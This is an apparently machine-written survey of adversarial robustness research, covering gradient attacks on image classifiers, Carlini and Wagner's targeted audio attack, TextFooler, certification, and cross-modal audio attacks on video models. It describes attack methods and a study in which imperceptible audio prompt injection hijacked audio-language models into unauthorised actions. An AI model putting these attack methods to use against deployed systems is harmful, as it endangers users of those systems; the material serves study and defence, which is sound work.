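# Research gaps in adversarial robustness: certification, training cost and cross-modal attacks

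## What adversarial examples are and how robustness is measured

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine-learning model to keep giving the right output when someone deliberately alters its input. An adversarial example is an input altered so that the model gives a wrong or unwanted output. In the usual illustration, which *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) repeats, a network correctly labels a picture of a panda, then gives it a different label after an attacker changes the pixel values very slightly, although the two pictures look the same to a person. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, calls this an evasion attack and distinguishes it from attacks that corrupt a model's training data or extract private information from it.

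Evasion attacks predate deep learning, and by 2004 researchers had found adversarial examples for the linear classifiers in spam filters. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, coined the term "adversarial examples" and showed that barely perceptible changes could make deep image classifiers fail. Biggio and colleagues independently published a similar method the same year. Szegedy's group also found that an adversarial example made for one model often works on another, a property called transfer. When they made examples for one handwritten-digit network, a smaller network misread 20.3% of them but made no errors on images with larger random noise. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, then introduced a one-step attack that needs little computation and attributed the weakness to the models'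 linearity. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treated attack and defence as two parts of one optimisation problem and trained networks against a stronger, multi-step attack. Vassilev and colleagues still count that kind of training among the most promising defences.

Three gaps remain. First, few defences come with guarantees. The evidence for most of them is that they have survived the attacks tried so far, and Vassilev and colleagues point out that the widely used learning algorithms lack the kind of security proofs that modern cryptography often relies on. Second, robust training takes a lot of computation, because the trainer has to keep attacking the model while training it. Third, researchers understand little about attacks that cross between text, sound and images. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language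 Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) compares in detail 65 works on language models that take several kinds of input, of which 58 involve images or video and only 9 involve audio.

### The attacker's problem

Write x for the input, y for its correct label and θ for the model's weights. The loss L(θ, x, y) is the number that training drives down, and it is large when the model assigns the correct label a low probability. The attacker looks for a change δ that drives it back up:

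maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The limit ε, called the perturbation budget, is the largest change the attacker may make. An attacker who wants one particular wrong answer minimises the loss for that answer instead. Szegedy and colleagues had earlier fixed the wrong label and searched for the smallest change that produces it. Fixing the budget makes models easier to compare, since all are tested against an attacker with the same limit.

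The size of a change to an image depends on how it is measured. A colour image in CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs, has 32 × 32 pixels and consists of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers, which researchers usually scale to lie between 0 and 1. L∞ is the largest change to any one number, L2 is the straight-line distance (the square root of the sum of the squared changes), and L0 is how many numbers changed. If an attacker shifts every number by 8/255, or eight of the 255 steps between black and full brightness, the change has an L∞ size of about 0.03, an L2 size of 1.74 and an L0 size of 3,072. If the attacker instead changes a single number from 0 to 1, all three sizes are 1. The first change is about thirty times smaller than the second by L∞ but larger by L2, and a model that resists one may well fail on the other.

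None of these measures captures how similar two images look to a person. Rotating a photograph by a few degrees leaves the subject obvious, but it changes most of the pixels and falls far outside a small L∞ budget. Mądry and colleagues, who worked with L∞, called fuller notions of perceptual similarity an important direction for future research.

Goodfellow and colleagues used a linear classifier, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, to explain why invisible changes can have a large effect. For example, a classifier might have 3,072 inputs, each with a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01, and label a picture "cat" when the score is positive. To lower the score, an attacker reduces every input that has a positive weight by 8/255 and raises every input that has a negative weight by the same amount. Each change is too small to see and lowers the score by only about 0.0003,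 but together they lower it by 3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.96. A picture that scored +0.5 would then score −0.46 and no longer be classified as a cat.

Random noise of the same size does far less harm because most of the changes cancel when their directions are random. The score typically moves by about 0.017, some 55 times less. A model's tolerance of noise is therefore weak evidence of its robustness. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a digit classifier on two versions of random noise as a defence, and it still misread 86.2% and 90.4% of adversarial examples, compared with 89.4% with no defence. Training on adversarial examples reduced the error to 17.9%.

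In general, with n inputs and an average weight of size m, the score moves by ε·m·n. For a fixed budget ε, this change grows with the number of inputs, so models with more inputs are easier to attack. Goodfellow and colleagues confirmed this on a linear model that tells handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% under an L∞ budget of 0.25. People can see a change of this size but can still read the digits.

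It is less clear whether the linear account also explains why deep networks are easy to fool. Many deep networks compute functions made of flat pieces joined at bends, and the linear account assumes that an image and its adversarial counterpart lie on the same piece. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this assumption and found that the two lay on different pieces, with more bending along the attack direction than along a random one. The arithmetic above still proves that a model can be simple, accurate and easy to fool.

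### How attackers search

For a linear classifier the worst change follows directly from the signs of the weights. In a deep network the best direction varies from point to point, so the attacker has to search. Goodfellow's one-step attack, the fast gradient sign method, computes the gradient of the loss once and moves every input by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss. Projected gradient descent, the method Mądry and colleagues used, takes many smaller steps:

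1. Pick a random starting point within the budget around the original input.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. Its sign shows, for every number in the input, whether raising or lowering that number increases the loss.
3. Move every number a small distance α in that direction.
4. Project the result back into the budget. If a pixel began at 100 on the 255-step scale and the budget is 8 steps, it may range from 92 to 108, and a step that takes it to 110 ends at 108.
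5. Repeat from step 2 until the loss stops rising. Then start again from other random points and keep the result with the highest loss.

In symbols, one round for an L∞ budget is

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)))

where Π stands for the projection. (The name says "descent" because the procedure descends on the negative of the loss.)

The search may stop at a local peak in the loss and miss a higher one. To test this, Mądry and colleagues restarted it 100,000 times on each of several images. The end points were far apart, but their losses clustered tightly, without outliers. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would find much higher peaks, though they acknowledged that isolated ones could exist. Their evidence covers only small images and one family of attacks.

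Projected gradient descent needs access to the model's weights to compute gradients. Attacks with this access are called white-box attacks, and attacks without it are called black-box attacks. A black-box attacker can query the model and use its answers to estimate how to change the input. Vassilev and colleagues report that this now typically takes fewer than 1,000 queries. The attacker can also build adversarial examples on a substitute model and rely on them transferring to the target. Criminals may not need either method. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial phishing-page detector in which researchers picked out 100 adversarial examples from 4,600 pages that the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had made them by cropping, masking or blurring images, without using optimisation.

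A serious test of a defence must include adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of how the defence works. Some defences made the gradients useless to the attacker without removing the adversarial examples, so projected gradient descent failed and the model looked robust. Researchers then broke those defences by substituting an approximate gradient. Carlini and Wagner bypassed 10 methods for detecting adversarial examples, and Tramèr and colleagues later got past 13 published defences with attacks tailored to each.

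### Robust accuracy and certified accuracy

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly under every change within the budget. For a deep network, there are far too many possible changes to check one by one, so researchers bound this share from above and below.

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under the strongest attacks tried. It is an upper bound on the model's true robustness, because an input that survives these attacks may still fall to one that nobody has tried. For example, the same CIFAR-10 network from Mądry and colleagues scored 64% against black-box attacks and 46% against white-box attacks. The second figure is closer to the network's true robustness because the white-box attacks were stronger.

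Standard suites of attacks reduce the problem. AutoAttack, introduced in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), combines four different attacks and counts an input as broken if any of them succeeds. Using several attacks matters because some models stop one almost completely but fail against another. But the suite is fixed, and someone can always develop a better attack. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, lists each model's accuracy under AutoAttack alongside the best known figure. It had more than 120 defended models when *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) used it.

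A certificate is a proof that no change within a budget alters the model's output on a given input. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and that have such a proof, so it is a lower bound on the model's accuracy under any attack within the budget. For the linear classifier, no change of up to 8/255 per input can move the score by more than 0.96. A picture that scores +1.5 will therefore still score at least +0.54 and be classified as a cat after any attack within that budget, including attacks that nobody has invented yet.

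For a linear classifier, this calculation decides every case exactly, so the two kinds of accuracy are equal. For a deep network, the prover has to approximate. A common approach is to bound the Lipschitz constant, which is the most the output can change per unit of change in the input. Computing this constant exactly is intractable in general, so *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) follows earlier work in bounding each layer separately and multiplying the results. The product can overstate the whole network's sensitivity and leave some inputs without a certificate even though no attack could succeed on them, so certified accuracy is a lower bound on the network's true robust accuracy.

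Suppose a classifier gets 90 of 100 test images right, the best available attacks make it misclassify 40 of those, and a certification method proves 30 safe. Measured robust accuracy is 50% and certified accuracy is 30%, so true robust accuracy is between 30% and 50%. The remaining 20 images have been neither broken nor proved safe, and the range narrows as better attacks break some of them or better proofs show that some are safe.

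Certified accuracy, the lower figure, holds for only one distance measure and one budget, so an L2 certificate does not guarantee robustness to rotation. Some certificates are also statistical. Randomized smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an input and derives a certificate from the vote, and the resulting bound holds only with high probability (*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, 2019). Within these limits, certified accuracy is informative about future inputs as well as the test set. *Is Certifying $\ell_p$ Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) proves that, if inputs with different labels are far enough apart, no attacker within the budget can push a model's expected accuracy below its certified accuracy on unaltered data.

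### Models with several inputs

Many current models accept more than one modality, or kind of input, such as text, sound, still images or video. Jain and colleagues describe such a model in three stages. An encoder for each modality turns its input Xᵢ into vectors, Zᵢ = Eᵢ(Xᵢ). A fusion step combines them into one joint representation, Z = f(Z₁, …, Zₙ). A decoder then produces the output, Y = g(Z). The attacker can add a change δᵢ to each input, with a separate budget εᵢ for each modality because a change of 0.03 to a pixel isn't comparable to a change of 0.03 to a sound wave.

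A single-modality attack alters one input to change the model's answer about that same input. For example, altered pixels can make a model misdescribe a picture. A cross-modal attack alters one modality to change how the model interprets another or answers questions about it. For example, an altered soundtrack might make a model misreport what a video shows. In a joint attack, the attacker alters two or more modalities, choosing changes that work in combination.

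These stages also help locate the errors that a cross-modal attack causes. If the attacker changes only the sound, the video encoder still receives the same frames and returns the same vectors. Any new mistake about the video must then arise in the fusion step or the decoder, so strengthening the video encoder will not prevent it. Vassilev and colleagues report that changing one modality can make models fail across a wide range of tasks, even though the remaining inputs still contain the right information.

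An attacker who can alter several inputs together can in principle do at least as well as one who can alter only one, because they can leave the others unchanged. Finding a good combination of changes is harder. *Band Together* (2026) studies attacks that promote items in recommender systems by altering the vectors for their images and descriptions. It argues that different groups of users drive the image and text gradients, so simply adding the two pulls the attack in conflicting directions.

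Papers use the word "cross-modal" loosely, which makes their success rates hard to compare. *Adversarial Attacks in Multimodal Systems* (Kapoor, Pradhan and colleagues, 2025) defines a cross-modal attack much as above, but lists jailbreaking (getting a model to produce output that its developers trained it to refuse) among the most common examples, although many jailbreaks use only text. It also counts attacks on speech recognition as voice attacks on text because the output is a transcript, although such a system has only one input. Jain and colleagues apply the word to commands hidden in an image or a recording, where the attacker aims to take over the model's instructions, not to distort its reading of some other input. *Band Together* uses the word to describe the conflict between two gradients in an attack that alters image and text together.

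## Why attacks on images, speech and text are studied separately

Most research on adversarial examples deals with one medium at a time. The target model accepts only images, speech or text, and researchers measure the attack in units that apply only to that medium. Three early lines of attack set this pattern. Starting in 2013, researchers attacked image classifiers with small pixel changes. An attack in 2018 controlled a speech recogniser's transcript by faintly altering the recording, and one in 2019 replaced words with synonyms to attack text classifiers. The models defeated in this work are small by current standards, but the attacks show where the media differ and where researchers simply kept to their own field.

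### Three founding attacks

Image attacks came first. The one-step attack by Goodfellow and colleagues suits image classifiers because an attacker can change pixel values by small amounts and the model outputs one probability for each label. The attack succeeds if any wrong label receives the highest probability.

Speech recognition seemed much harder to attack. The best earlier targeted attack could only make a recogniser output phrases that sounded like the original. Carlini and Wagner (2018) removed that limit in *Audio Adversarial Examples*. They had full access to the weights of the system they attacked, Mozilla's version of DeepSpeech, a neural network that turns speech into text. They chose a phrase in advance and counted an attack as successful only if the transcript matched it exactly, because an attacker gains little from a misspelt word.

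DeepSpeech receives 16,000 numbers for each second of sound. A preprocessing step cuts the recording into 50 frames per second and converts each frame into frequencies. The network then gives, for every frame, a probability for each letter, for a space and for a blank. To turn a sequence of these characters into a phrase, the system merges repeats and drops blanks, so "a, a, b, blank, blank, b" becomes "abb". Many sequences reduce to the same phrase p, and the probability of the phrase is the sum over all of them:

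Pr(p) = Σ_π ∏ᵢ yᵢ(πᵢ)

Here π runs over the sequences that reduce to p, and yᵢ(πᵢ) is the probability that the network gives character πᵢ in frame i. Training raises this probability for the correct phrase. Carlini and Wagner raised it for a phrase of their choice, by changing the recording and leaving the network alone. They minimised

‖δ‖₂² + c · ℓ(x + δ, t)

where x is the recording, δ the change, t the target phrase, ℓ the negative logarithm of the target's probability, and c a weight that balances a quiet change against a successful one. They also capped the loudness of δ, and lowered the cap after each success until they could find no quieter solution.

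The attack was tried on 100 recordings, with 10 wrong target phrases for each, and succeeded in all 1,000 cases. On average, the change was 31 decibels quieter than the recording, which the paper compares to the difference between background noise in a quiet room and a person talking. The attack could also make DeepSpeech transcribe classical music as speech, with a louder change (20 decibels below the music), or transcribe nothing while someone spoke, with a change more than 45 decibels below the speech.

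Text gives the attacker no small steps to take, since a word is either replaced or left alone. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, attacked text classifiers with a program called TextFooler, which works in three stages:

1. Delete each word in turn and record how far the model's confidence in the correct label falls. The words with the largest falls matter most.
2. For the most important word, list close synonyms with the same part of speech, and discard any that change the meaning of the sentence too much according to a separate model that compares sentences.
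3. If a remaining synonym changes the label, keep the one closest in meaning and stop. Otherwise keep the one that lowers the confidence most and go on to the next word.

TextFooler is a black-box attack because it needs only the model's confidence scores. Its hardest target was BERT, a pre-trained language model that Jin and colleagues adapted to each task. BERT's accuracy on IMDB film reviews fell from 90.9% to 13.6% after TextFooler changed 6.1% of the words, using an average of 1,134 queries per review. The accuracy of an older recurrent network fell from 89.8% to 0.3% on the same task. Jin and colleagues write in their introduction that the attack reduced almost every model's accuracy to below 10%, but BERT stayed above 10% on four of the five classification datasets.

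These results don't show which medium is easiest to attack, because the three attacks differ in more than the medium. Carlini and Wagner's speech attack had to make the model output one exact phrase out of an enormous number, whereas the image attack and TextFooler only had to cause a wrong label. The speech and image attacks also had access to the model's weights, which TextFooler did not.

| | Images | Speech | Text |
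|---|---|---|---|
| Founding attack | One gradient step on the pixels (2014) | Carlini and Wagner on DeepSpeech (2018) | TextFooler, by Jin and colleagues (2019) |
| What the attacker varies | Pixel values | Values in the sound wave | Whole words |
| Goal | Any wrong label | One exact phrase | Any wrong label |
| Access to the model | Weights | Weights | Confidence scores |
| Do gradients apply directly? | Yes, and one step can be enough | Yes, but hitting a chosen phrase takes many steps | Only as a guide to which words to try |
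| Meaning of "unnoticeable" | Small distance in pixel values | Quiet compared with the recording, or masked by it | Same meaning to a reader |
| Between attacker and model | Nothing for a file; a camera for a physical object | Nothing for a file; a loudspeaker, a room and a microphone for played sound | A tokeniser, which splits text into units from a fixed vocabulary |
| Result | Digit classifier misread 89.4% of altered images | 1,000 of 1,000 attempts succeeded | BERT's accuracy on IMDB reviews fell from 90.9% to 13.6% |

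### How the search differs

A sound wave, like an image, consists of numbers that can be changed slightly, so an attacker can follow gradients through a speech recogniser. But Carlini and Wagner could not make a recogniser output a chosen phrase with the one-step attack that worked on images. The step lowered the loss quickly at first, faster than moving towards a known adversarial example, but the loss then levelled off far from the target. They attributed this to the conversion into frequencies and to the network's many recurrent layers, and concluded that the linear explanation of adversarial examples does not hold for sound.

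That conclusion is probably too broad. One-step attacks on images usually aim for any wrong output, and a single step could still make DeepSpeech produce some wrong transcript, so at least part of the contrast comes from the harder goal. Many-step methods such as projected gradient descent work on both images and speech, which in this respect are closer to each other than either is to text.

A language model turns each word into a vector, and an attacker with the model's weights can use the gradient to compute which way to move that vector. A small move in that direction almost always ends at a vector that belongs to no word. The gradient can still help the attacker decide which words matter and which replacements look promising, but the attacker then has to test real words. Kapoor and colleagues trace this approach from HotFlip, which used gradients to find the characters most worth changing,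 to the later Greedy Coordinate Gradient attack, whose results transferred to commercial language models.

The number of possible combinations of word substitutions soon rules out an exhaustive search. If each word in a 20-word review has 10 possible substitutes, there are 11²⁰ versions of the review, or about 7 × 10²⁰. TextFooler needed only 166 queries on average to attack BERT on reviews of about that length, because it handles one word at a time and never revisits earlier substitutions. It may therefore miss successful combinations, so BERT's accuracy under TextFooler is only an upper bound on its true robustness.

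### How each field defines an unnoticeable change

Carlini and Wagner deliberately copied the convention for images. They measured the largest change to any one value in the recording, as L∞ does for pixels, and expressed it relative to the recording's own peak:

dBₓ(δ) = 20 · log₁₀(max |δᵢ|) − 20 · log₁₀(max |xᵢ|)

At −31 decibels, the largest change is about 2.8% of the recording's peak. This is close to the common image budget of 8/255, or 3.1% of the full brightness range. The image budget is the same for every picture, but the speech budget scales with the recording's peak, so it allows a larger change in a loud recording than in a quiet one.

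The changes also varied widely around the average. For 95% of the examples, the change was between 15 and 45 decibels quieter than the recording, so its peak was between 0.6% and 18% of the original. A listener may well notice the louder ones. Carlini and Wagner concede that their measure is imperfect. One reason is that a loud sound masks quieter ones at nearby frequencies, so the same change can be inaudible under a voice but noticeable in a pause. Kapoor and colleagues describe a later attack by Qin and colleagues that used masking to make the change inaudible. Measures based on masking fit human hearing better than peak loudness does, but they have no obvious meaning for pixels.

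In text, a reader can see every replaced word. The attacker therefore tries to preserve the meaning, so that a person would still give the original label. To enforce this, Jin and colleagues require a similarity score between the original and altered texts to stay above a threshold. This replaces an exactly computable distance with a score from another model, which can be wrong.

Jin and colleagues checked their own attack by giving human judges original and altered texts in mixed order and asking for labels. The labels for the two versions matched for 92% of short film reviews and 85% of sentence pairs from SNLI, a dataset in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from another. In some of the remaining cases, the attack may have changed the correct answer, so a model that changed its answer too would have made no mistake. In their example, "a kid is running" follows from a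 picture caption about a kid running, but "a girl is running" does not, although a thesaurus might treat "kid" and "girl" as close.

The automatic score also rated the altered SNLI sentences as less similar to the originals than human judges did, with averages of 0.45 and 0.86 on scales from 0 to 1. Jin and colleagues explain that the score is unreliable for very short texts. Removing the similarity check lowered BERT's accuracy under attack on short film reviews from 11.5% to 6.2%. A success rate against a text classifier therefore means little unless the reader knows how strictly the attacker had to preserve the meaning, and there is no standard unit for stating this.

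### What stands between the attacker and the model

Carlini and Wagner gave their recordings to DeepSpeech as files. When they played the recordings through a loudspeaker and recorded them again, the attack failed, and even faint random noise made it fail. To withstand such noise, the change had to be about 10 decibels louder, or roughly three times the amplitude. To withstand MP3 compression, it had to be about 15 decibels louder, or roughly six times the amplitude. Making the attack more reliable therefore also made the change easier to hear.

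Early image attacks had also assumed that inputs went directly to the model, but researchers later made physical objects that fooled a classifier through a camera. Carlini and Wagner expected the same progress in speech, and it happened. *Investigating Vulnerabilities and Defenses Against Audio-Visual Attacks* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) lists a physical attack on commercial speech-recognition services that works without access to their weights, and another that disguises its changes as natural echo. Rooms add echo to sound anyway, so it is a plausible disguise, but it is also an obstacle the attacker has to plan for. Cameras add different distortions, such as changes of angle and lighting, so a method for surviving one channel will not automatically work for the other.

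Typed text reaches the model exactly as the attacker wrote it. The tokeniser always splits the same text into the same units from a fixed vocabulary, so the attacker needs no margin for noise. However, the attacker can only use inputs that the vocabulary can represent, which is why the search is hard.

### Where the research has gone

The imbalance between media persists in research on models that accept more than one. Of the 65 works in the survey by Jain and colleagues, 58 involve images or video. The other seven use no visual input; five are on audio and two on text alone. Four of the 58 alter images and also involve audio, which brings the total for audio to nine.

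The counts depend on the survey's inclusion rules. The survey included only peer-reviewed works in English that tested a deliberate attack on a model that takes at least two modalities and has a language model at its core. An attack that altered only one input qualified if researchers tested it on such a model. Attacks on plain speech recognisers, image classifiers or text-only language models did not qualify. These rules leave out most of the older research on sound. Of the 25 attacks in Wen and colleagues' main table of adversarial attacks, 16 target speech recognition.

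Jain and colleagues apply their rules inconsistently. Their nine audio works include Carlini and Wagner's attack on DeepSpeech, which has no language model of the required kind, and DolphinAttack, a 2017 method for sending voice assistants commands that people cannot hear. Without these two, 7 of 63 works involve audio and 5 use no visual input, even though Jain and colleagues ran additional searches to make sure they covered audio attacks.

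A count of papers measures what researchers chose to study, not how many people use voice assistants, how often criminals attack them, or how likely an attack is to succeed. The success rates in the survey can't provide this information either, because they come from tests with different goals, budgets and models. Jain and colleagues interpret the numbers as uneven coverage and decline to compare the risks.

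The small number of audio papers doesn't mean that audio models are safe. *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, 2026) describes altered recordings that took control of 13 models that accept both sound and text. Chen and colleagues had the models' weights but didn't know what the user would ask. The attacks achieved average success rates of 79% to 96% on requests that had not been used to prepare them. They also induced commercial voice agents from Mistral AI and Microsoft Azure to carry out actions that the user had not authorised.

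### Technical and institutional reasons

The technical differences explain why text needed its own attacks, but they explain much less of the gap between research on images and research on sound. Attackers can use gradients in both media, and by 2018 Carlini and Wagner had reached a 100% success rate on audio with a harder goal than that of most image attacks. If technical difficulty decided what researchers study, work on sound should have caught up with work on images by now.

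Institutional reasons explain the gap better, although the evidence for them is circumstantial. Shared tests for image classifiers, such as RobustBench, let newcomers compare a defence directly with earlier ones. Jain and colleagues describe the evaluation of models that take several types of input as fragmented, particularly for combinations other than images and text. They also link the dominance of images to the available models, since image encoders matured early and products that combine images and text are common. Research communities divide the subject further. Jin and colleagues compared TextFooler only with other attacks on text, which suited their purpose, and Wen and colleagues found that earlier reviews of audio and video attacks each covered a single type of attack.

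The best argument for keeping the fields apart is that a precise limit on an attack's changes needs a precise measure of those changes. "No pixel changes by more than 8/255" defines an exact set of images, so a tester can check whether an attack stayed inside the set, and a certificate can cover all of it. Certificates for text need a different set, such as all versions with at most a certain number of changed words. Nobody has a way to convert between pixel steps, decibels and synonyms, and a single score that combined them would mostly reflect the weights its designer chose. Specialised work also remains useful when models combine media. According to Jain and colleagues, such models often reuse encoders trained on one medium and inherit their weaknesses, so a better defence for an image encoder can also help the larger model.

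This argument supports separate budgets, but it doesn't require separate research. Carlini and Wagner argued in 2018 that a method which really makes networks robust should help on other media too, and noted that, to their knowledge, researchers had tested every existing defence only on images. Comparing media can also show which findings are general. Jin and colleagues found that BERT's accuracy on short film reviews was 68.3% when randomly chosen words were replaced, but 11.5% when TextFooler chose the same share of words. On images, too, random noise is weak compared with a chosen change. Jin and colleagues also found that altered texts made for one model sometimes fooled another, as happens with images. Since both patterns appear in text, neither can depend on pixels or on inputs that vary smoothly.

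Newer models further weaken the technical case for studying these attacks separately. Of the 13 that Chen and colleagues attacked, four convert at least part of the sound into discrete units before the language model receives it. Ordinary gradients can't pass through that conversion, so attackers using sound face a problem previously associated with text. Vocabulary size seems to matter too. The attack did much worse on SpeechGPT, producing the intended response in only 23% to 57% of trials, depending on the kind of misbehaviour. Chen and colleagues attribute this to SpeechGPT's small vocabulary of 1,000 sound units, compared with more than 16,300 in two other models that use discrete units. SpeechGPT also differs from the others in other ways, so this result can't establish the cause, but a researcher who knew only the literature on waveforms would have no reason to investigate vocabulary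 size.

Studying media separately does the most harm where altering one medium affects how a model handles another. Kapoor and colleagues mapped which combinations researchers had studied by 2025, with text, sound, images and video each as the altered input and as the affected one. For attacks that search for a harmful change to the input, 8 of the 12 combinations of two different media had at least one study. That count is generous because it includes changes to single video frames as image attacks on video. The four combinations with no studies all involved video, and one of them was altering sound to affect how a model handles video.

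## Altered sound that changes what a model says about a video

Two studies test whether altering only a video's sound can change a model's answers about it. In *SOUNDBREAK*, Hussain, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) computed a sound that causes wrong answers when mixed into the soundtrack. In *A Systematic Study of Cross-Modal Typographic Attacks on Audio-Visual Reasoning*, Chen and Ghadiyaram (2026) added a synthetic voice that states a wrong answer. Both studies report high success rates, but the attacks exploit different weaknesses, and neither paper's headline rate is enough to show that the sound changed how the model interpreted the picture.

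### An optimised sound

Hussain and colleagues assume an attacker who has the model's weights, controls only the soundtrack, and wants the model to give any wrong answer. The attacker prepares one 10-second sound for many videos, without needing to know the video or the question in advance. The sound repeats if the clip is longer, and an L∞ budget limits its largest value. The success rate is the share of questions that the model gets wrong once the attacker adds the sound, counting only those it answers correctly with the original soundtrack.

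The three target models, VideoLLaMA2, Qwen 2.5 Omni and Qwen 3 Omni, accept sound, video and text. Most of the results come from VideoLLaMA2, which has one encoder for sound and another for frames. It puts the vectors from both encoders into a single sequence and passes them to a language model with 28 layers. In each layer, attention weights determine how much the language model draws on each vector. The questions come from three benchmarks. AVQA has multiple-choice questions about everyday scenes, and Music-AVQA has short-answer questions about musical performances. AVSD requires free-form descriptions of home videos, and another language model marks each description as correct or incorrect.

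Hussain and colleagues optimised a separate sound for each of six objectives. The encoder objective minimises the cosine similarity between the encoder's outputs for the original and altered recordings:

cos(E(x), E(x + δ)) = E(x) · E(x + δ) / (‖E(x)‖ ‖E(x + δ)‖)

Here x is the recording, δ the added sound and E the audio encoder. The similarity is 1 when the two outputs point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. This objective does not use the video, the question or the correct answer. Three others change the attention weights, by reducing those on the frames, raising those on the sound, or pushing all of them towards random values. A fifth changes the vectors inside the language model's layers, and the sixth lowers the probability of the correct answer. Hussain and colleagues also optimised a sound for all six objectives at once.

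The table gives success rates on VideoLLaMA2 for sounds optimised on AVQA. The last column converts the signal-to-noise ratios in the paper into energy.

| What the added sound targets | AVQA | Music-AVQA | Energy relative to the recording |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six objectives | 96.0% | 13.8% | 4.2 times |
| Audio encoder's output | 89.1% | 12.9% | 1.5 times |
| More attention to sound | 56.2% | 9.8% | 0.9 times |
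| Less attention to frames | 18.7% | 7.9% | 1.3 times |
| Random attention | 17.2% | 9.8% | 1.0 times |
| Vectors inside the language model | 15.1% | 10.3% | 0.9 times |
| Probability of the correct answer | 10.3% | 10.7% | 14.1 times |

The combined sound reduced VideoLLaMA2's accuracy on AVQA from 95.6% to 3.9%. Hussain and colleagues conclude that the audio encoder is the critical weak point, because attacking it alone worked almost as well. But the ranking of the attacks depends on how long the search runs. Lowering the probability of the correct answer succeeded 10.3% of the time in this comparison and 93.2% of the time in a longer search that used more clips. Success also varied with the random starting point, so small differences in the table mean little.

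People would probably hear the successful sounds. The paper's abstract describes successful attacks with low distortion, which it defines as the recording having more energy than the added sound and a perceptual distance score of at most 0.08. The sounds that reached 89% and 96% miss the energy threshold. The best sound that meets both thresholds is the one that draws more attention to itself. It reached 56% and still has about 93% of the recording's energy. Carlini and Wagner's changes to speech were typically far quieter. The perceptual score is also a doubtful measure of what people would hear, because its designers made it for images and Hussain and colleagues applied it to plots of the sound's frequencies. They report no listening test. *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?* (2025) reports a similar limit for models that clean up speech, where a single imperceptible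 change that works on many recordings is "not yet possible".

A loud sound might cause mistakes just by drowning out the original. Hussain and colleagues report no test with random noise of equal loudness, but their results partly address this possibility. The loudest sound had 14 times the energy of the recording but changed only 10.3% of the correct answers on AVQA, so loudness alone can't explain a rate of 89%. The model also scored below 25%, the accuracy it could still get by guessing among four options if it had only lost the soundtrack.

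The missing control matters more on AVSD, where every objective succeeded on 42% to 59% of the descriptions, including the objectives that had little effect on AVQA. Free descriptions vary in wording, and the language model that grades them may change its grade because of a small difference. Some of these failures might therefore occur with any added sound.

The sounds worked poorly outside the material used to make them. A sound optimised on Music-AVQA succeeded 89.1% of the time there but only 2.3% of the time on AVQA, against the same model. Transfer to other models was also limited, but the test was weak because it used the objective that lowers the probability of the correct answer, which rarely succeeded even on the models the sounds were made for. The resulting sound succeeded on 10.3% of questions on VideoLLaMA2, 4.6% on Qwen 2.5 Omni and 3.6% on Qwen 3 Omni. Sounds made for the two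 Qwen models succeeded only 5.1% and 4.4% of the time on their own targets. For the much stronger encoder attack, Hussain and colleagues compared only the encoders' outputs. The sound lowered the cosine similarity to 0.50 on VideoLLaMA2's encoder and to 0.62 on an unrelated network that labels sounds.

In July 2026, Hussain and colleagues published a peer-reviewed version that adds a fourth model and simulated room acoustics. They report that the attack still works under these acoustics and that transfer remains limited. Real playback is a harder test. In *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World* (2026), Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues played adversarial noise through the air and degraded the responses of models such as Qwen2-Audio, but their attack involved no video.

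### A voice that states a wrong answer

Chen and Ghadiyaram's attacker doesn't need the model's weights. For each question, they picked a wrong answer at random, had a speech synthesiser say it, and repeated the speech throughout the soundtrack. In other tests, they wrote the wrong answer on the frames or put it in the text prompt. The attack succeeds only if the model gives the chosen wrong answer, a stricter goal than that of Hussain and colleagues. The success rate covers all questions, including those the model gets wrong without an attack.

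The headline result is for Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash on WorldSense, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions about videos with sound. Misleading speech alone, with no text on the frames, raised the attack's success rate, the share of answers that matched the attacker's choice, by about 34 percentage points, from 9.53% to 43.41%. Accuracy fell from 69.3% to 37.2%. The 9.53% is the share of answers on unaltered videos that matched by accident, and it is close to what chance would produce. Gemini answered 30.7% of the unaltered questions wrongly, and each question has three wrong options, so a randomly chosen wrong option should match about 10.2% of the answers.

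Two other models were at least as easy to mislead. The success rate rose from 14.4% to 61.4% for Qwen3-Omni-30B and from 17.7% to 60.6% for Qwen2.5-Omni-7B. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was harder to mislead, and its rate rose from 10.0% to 32.2%. The content of the speech mattered, because random noise and unrelated speech left Qwen2.5-Omni-7B's rate at 16.0% and 17.1%, about the same as on unaltered videos.

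WorldSense does not separate questions about the picture from questions about the sound, so the 43.41% rate does not measure how often the voice changed Gemini's answers about the picture. MMA-Bench, which Chen, Chakka and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Some Modalities are More Equal Than Others*, is better suited to measuring this. In its matched clips, a visible object makes the sound, and the model answers one question about the picture and another about the sound.

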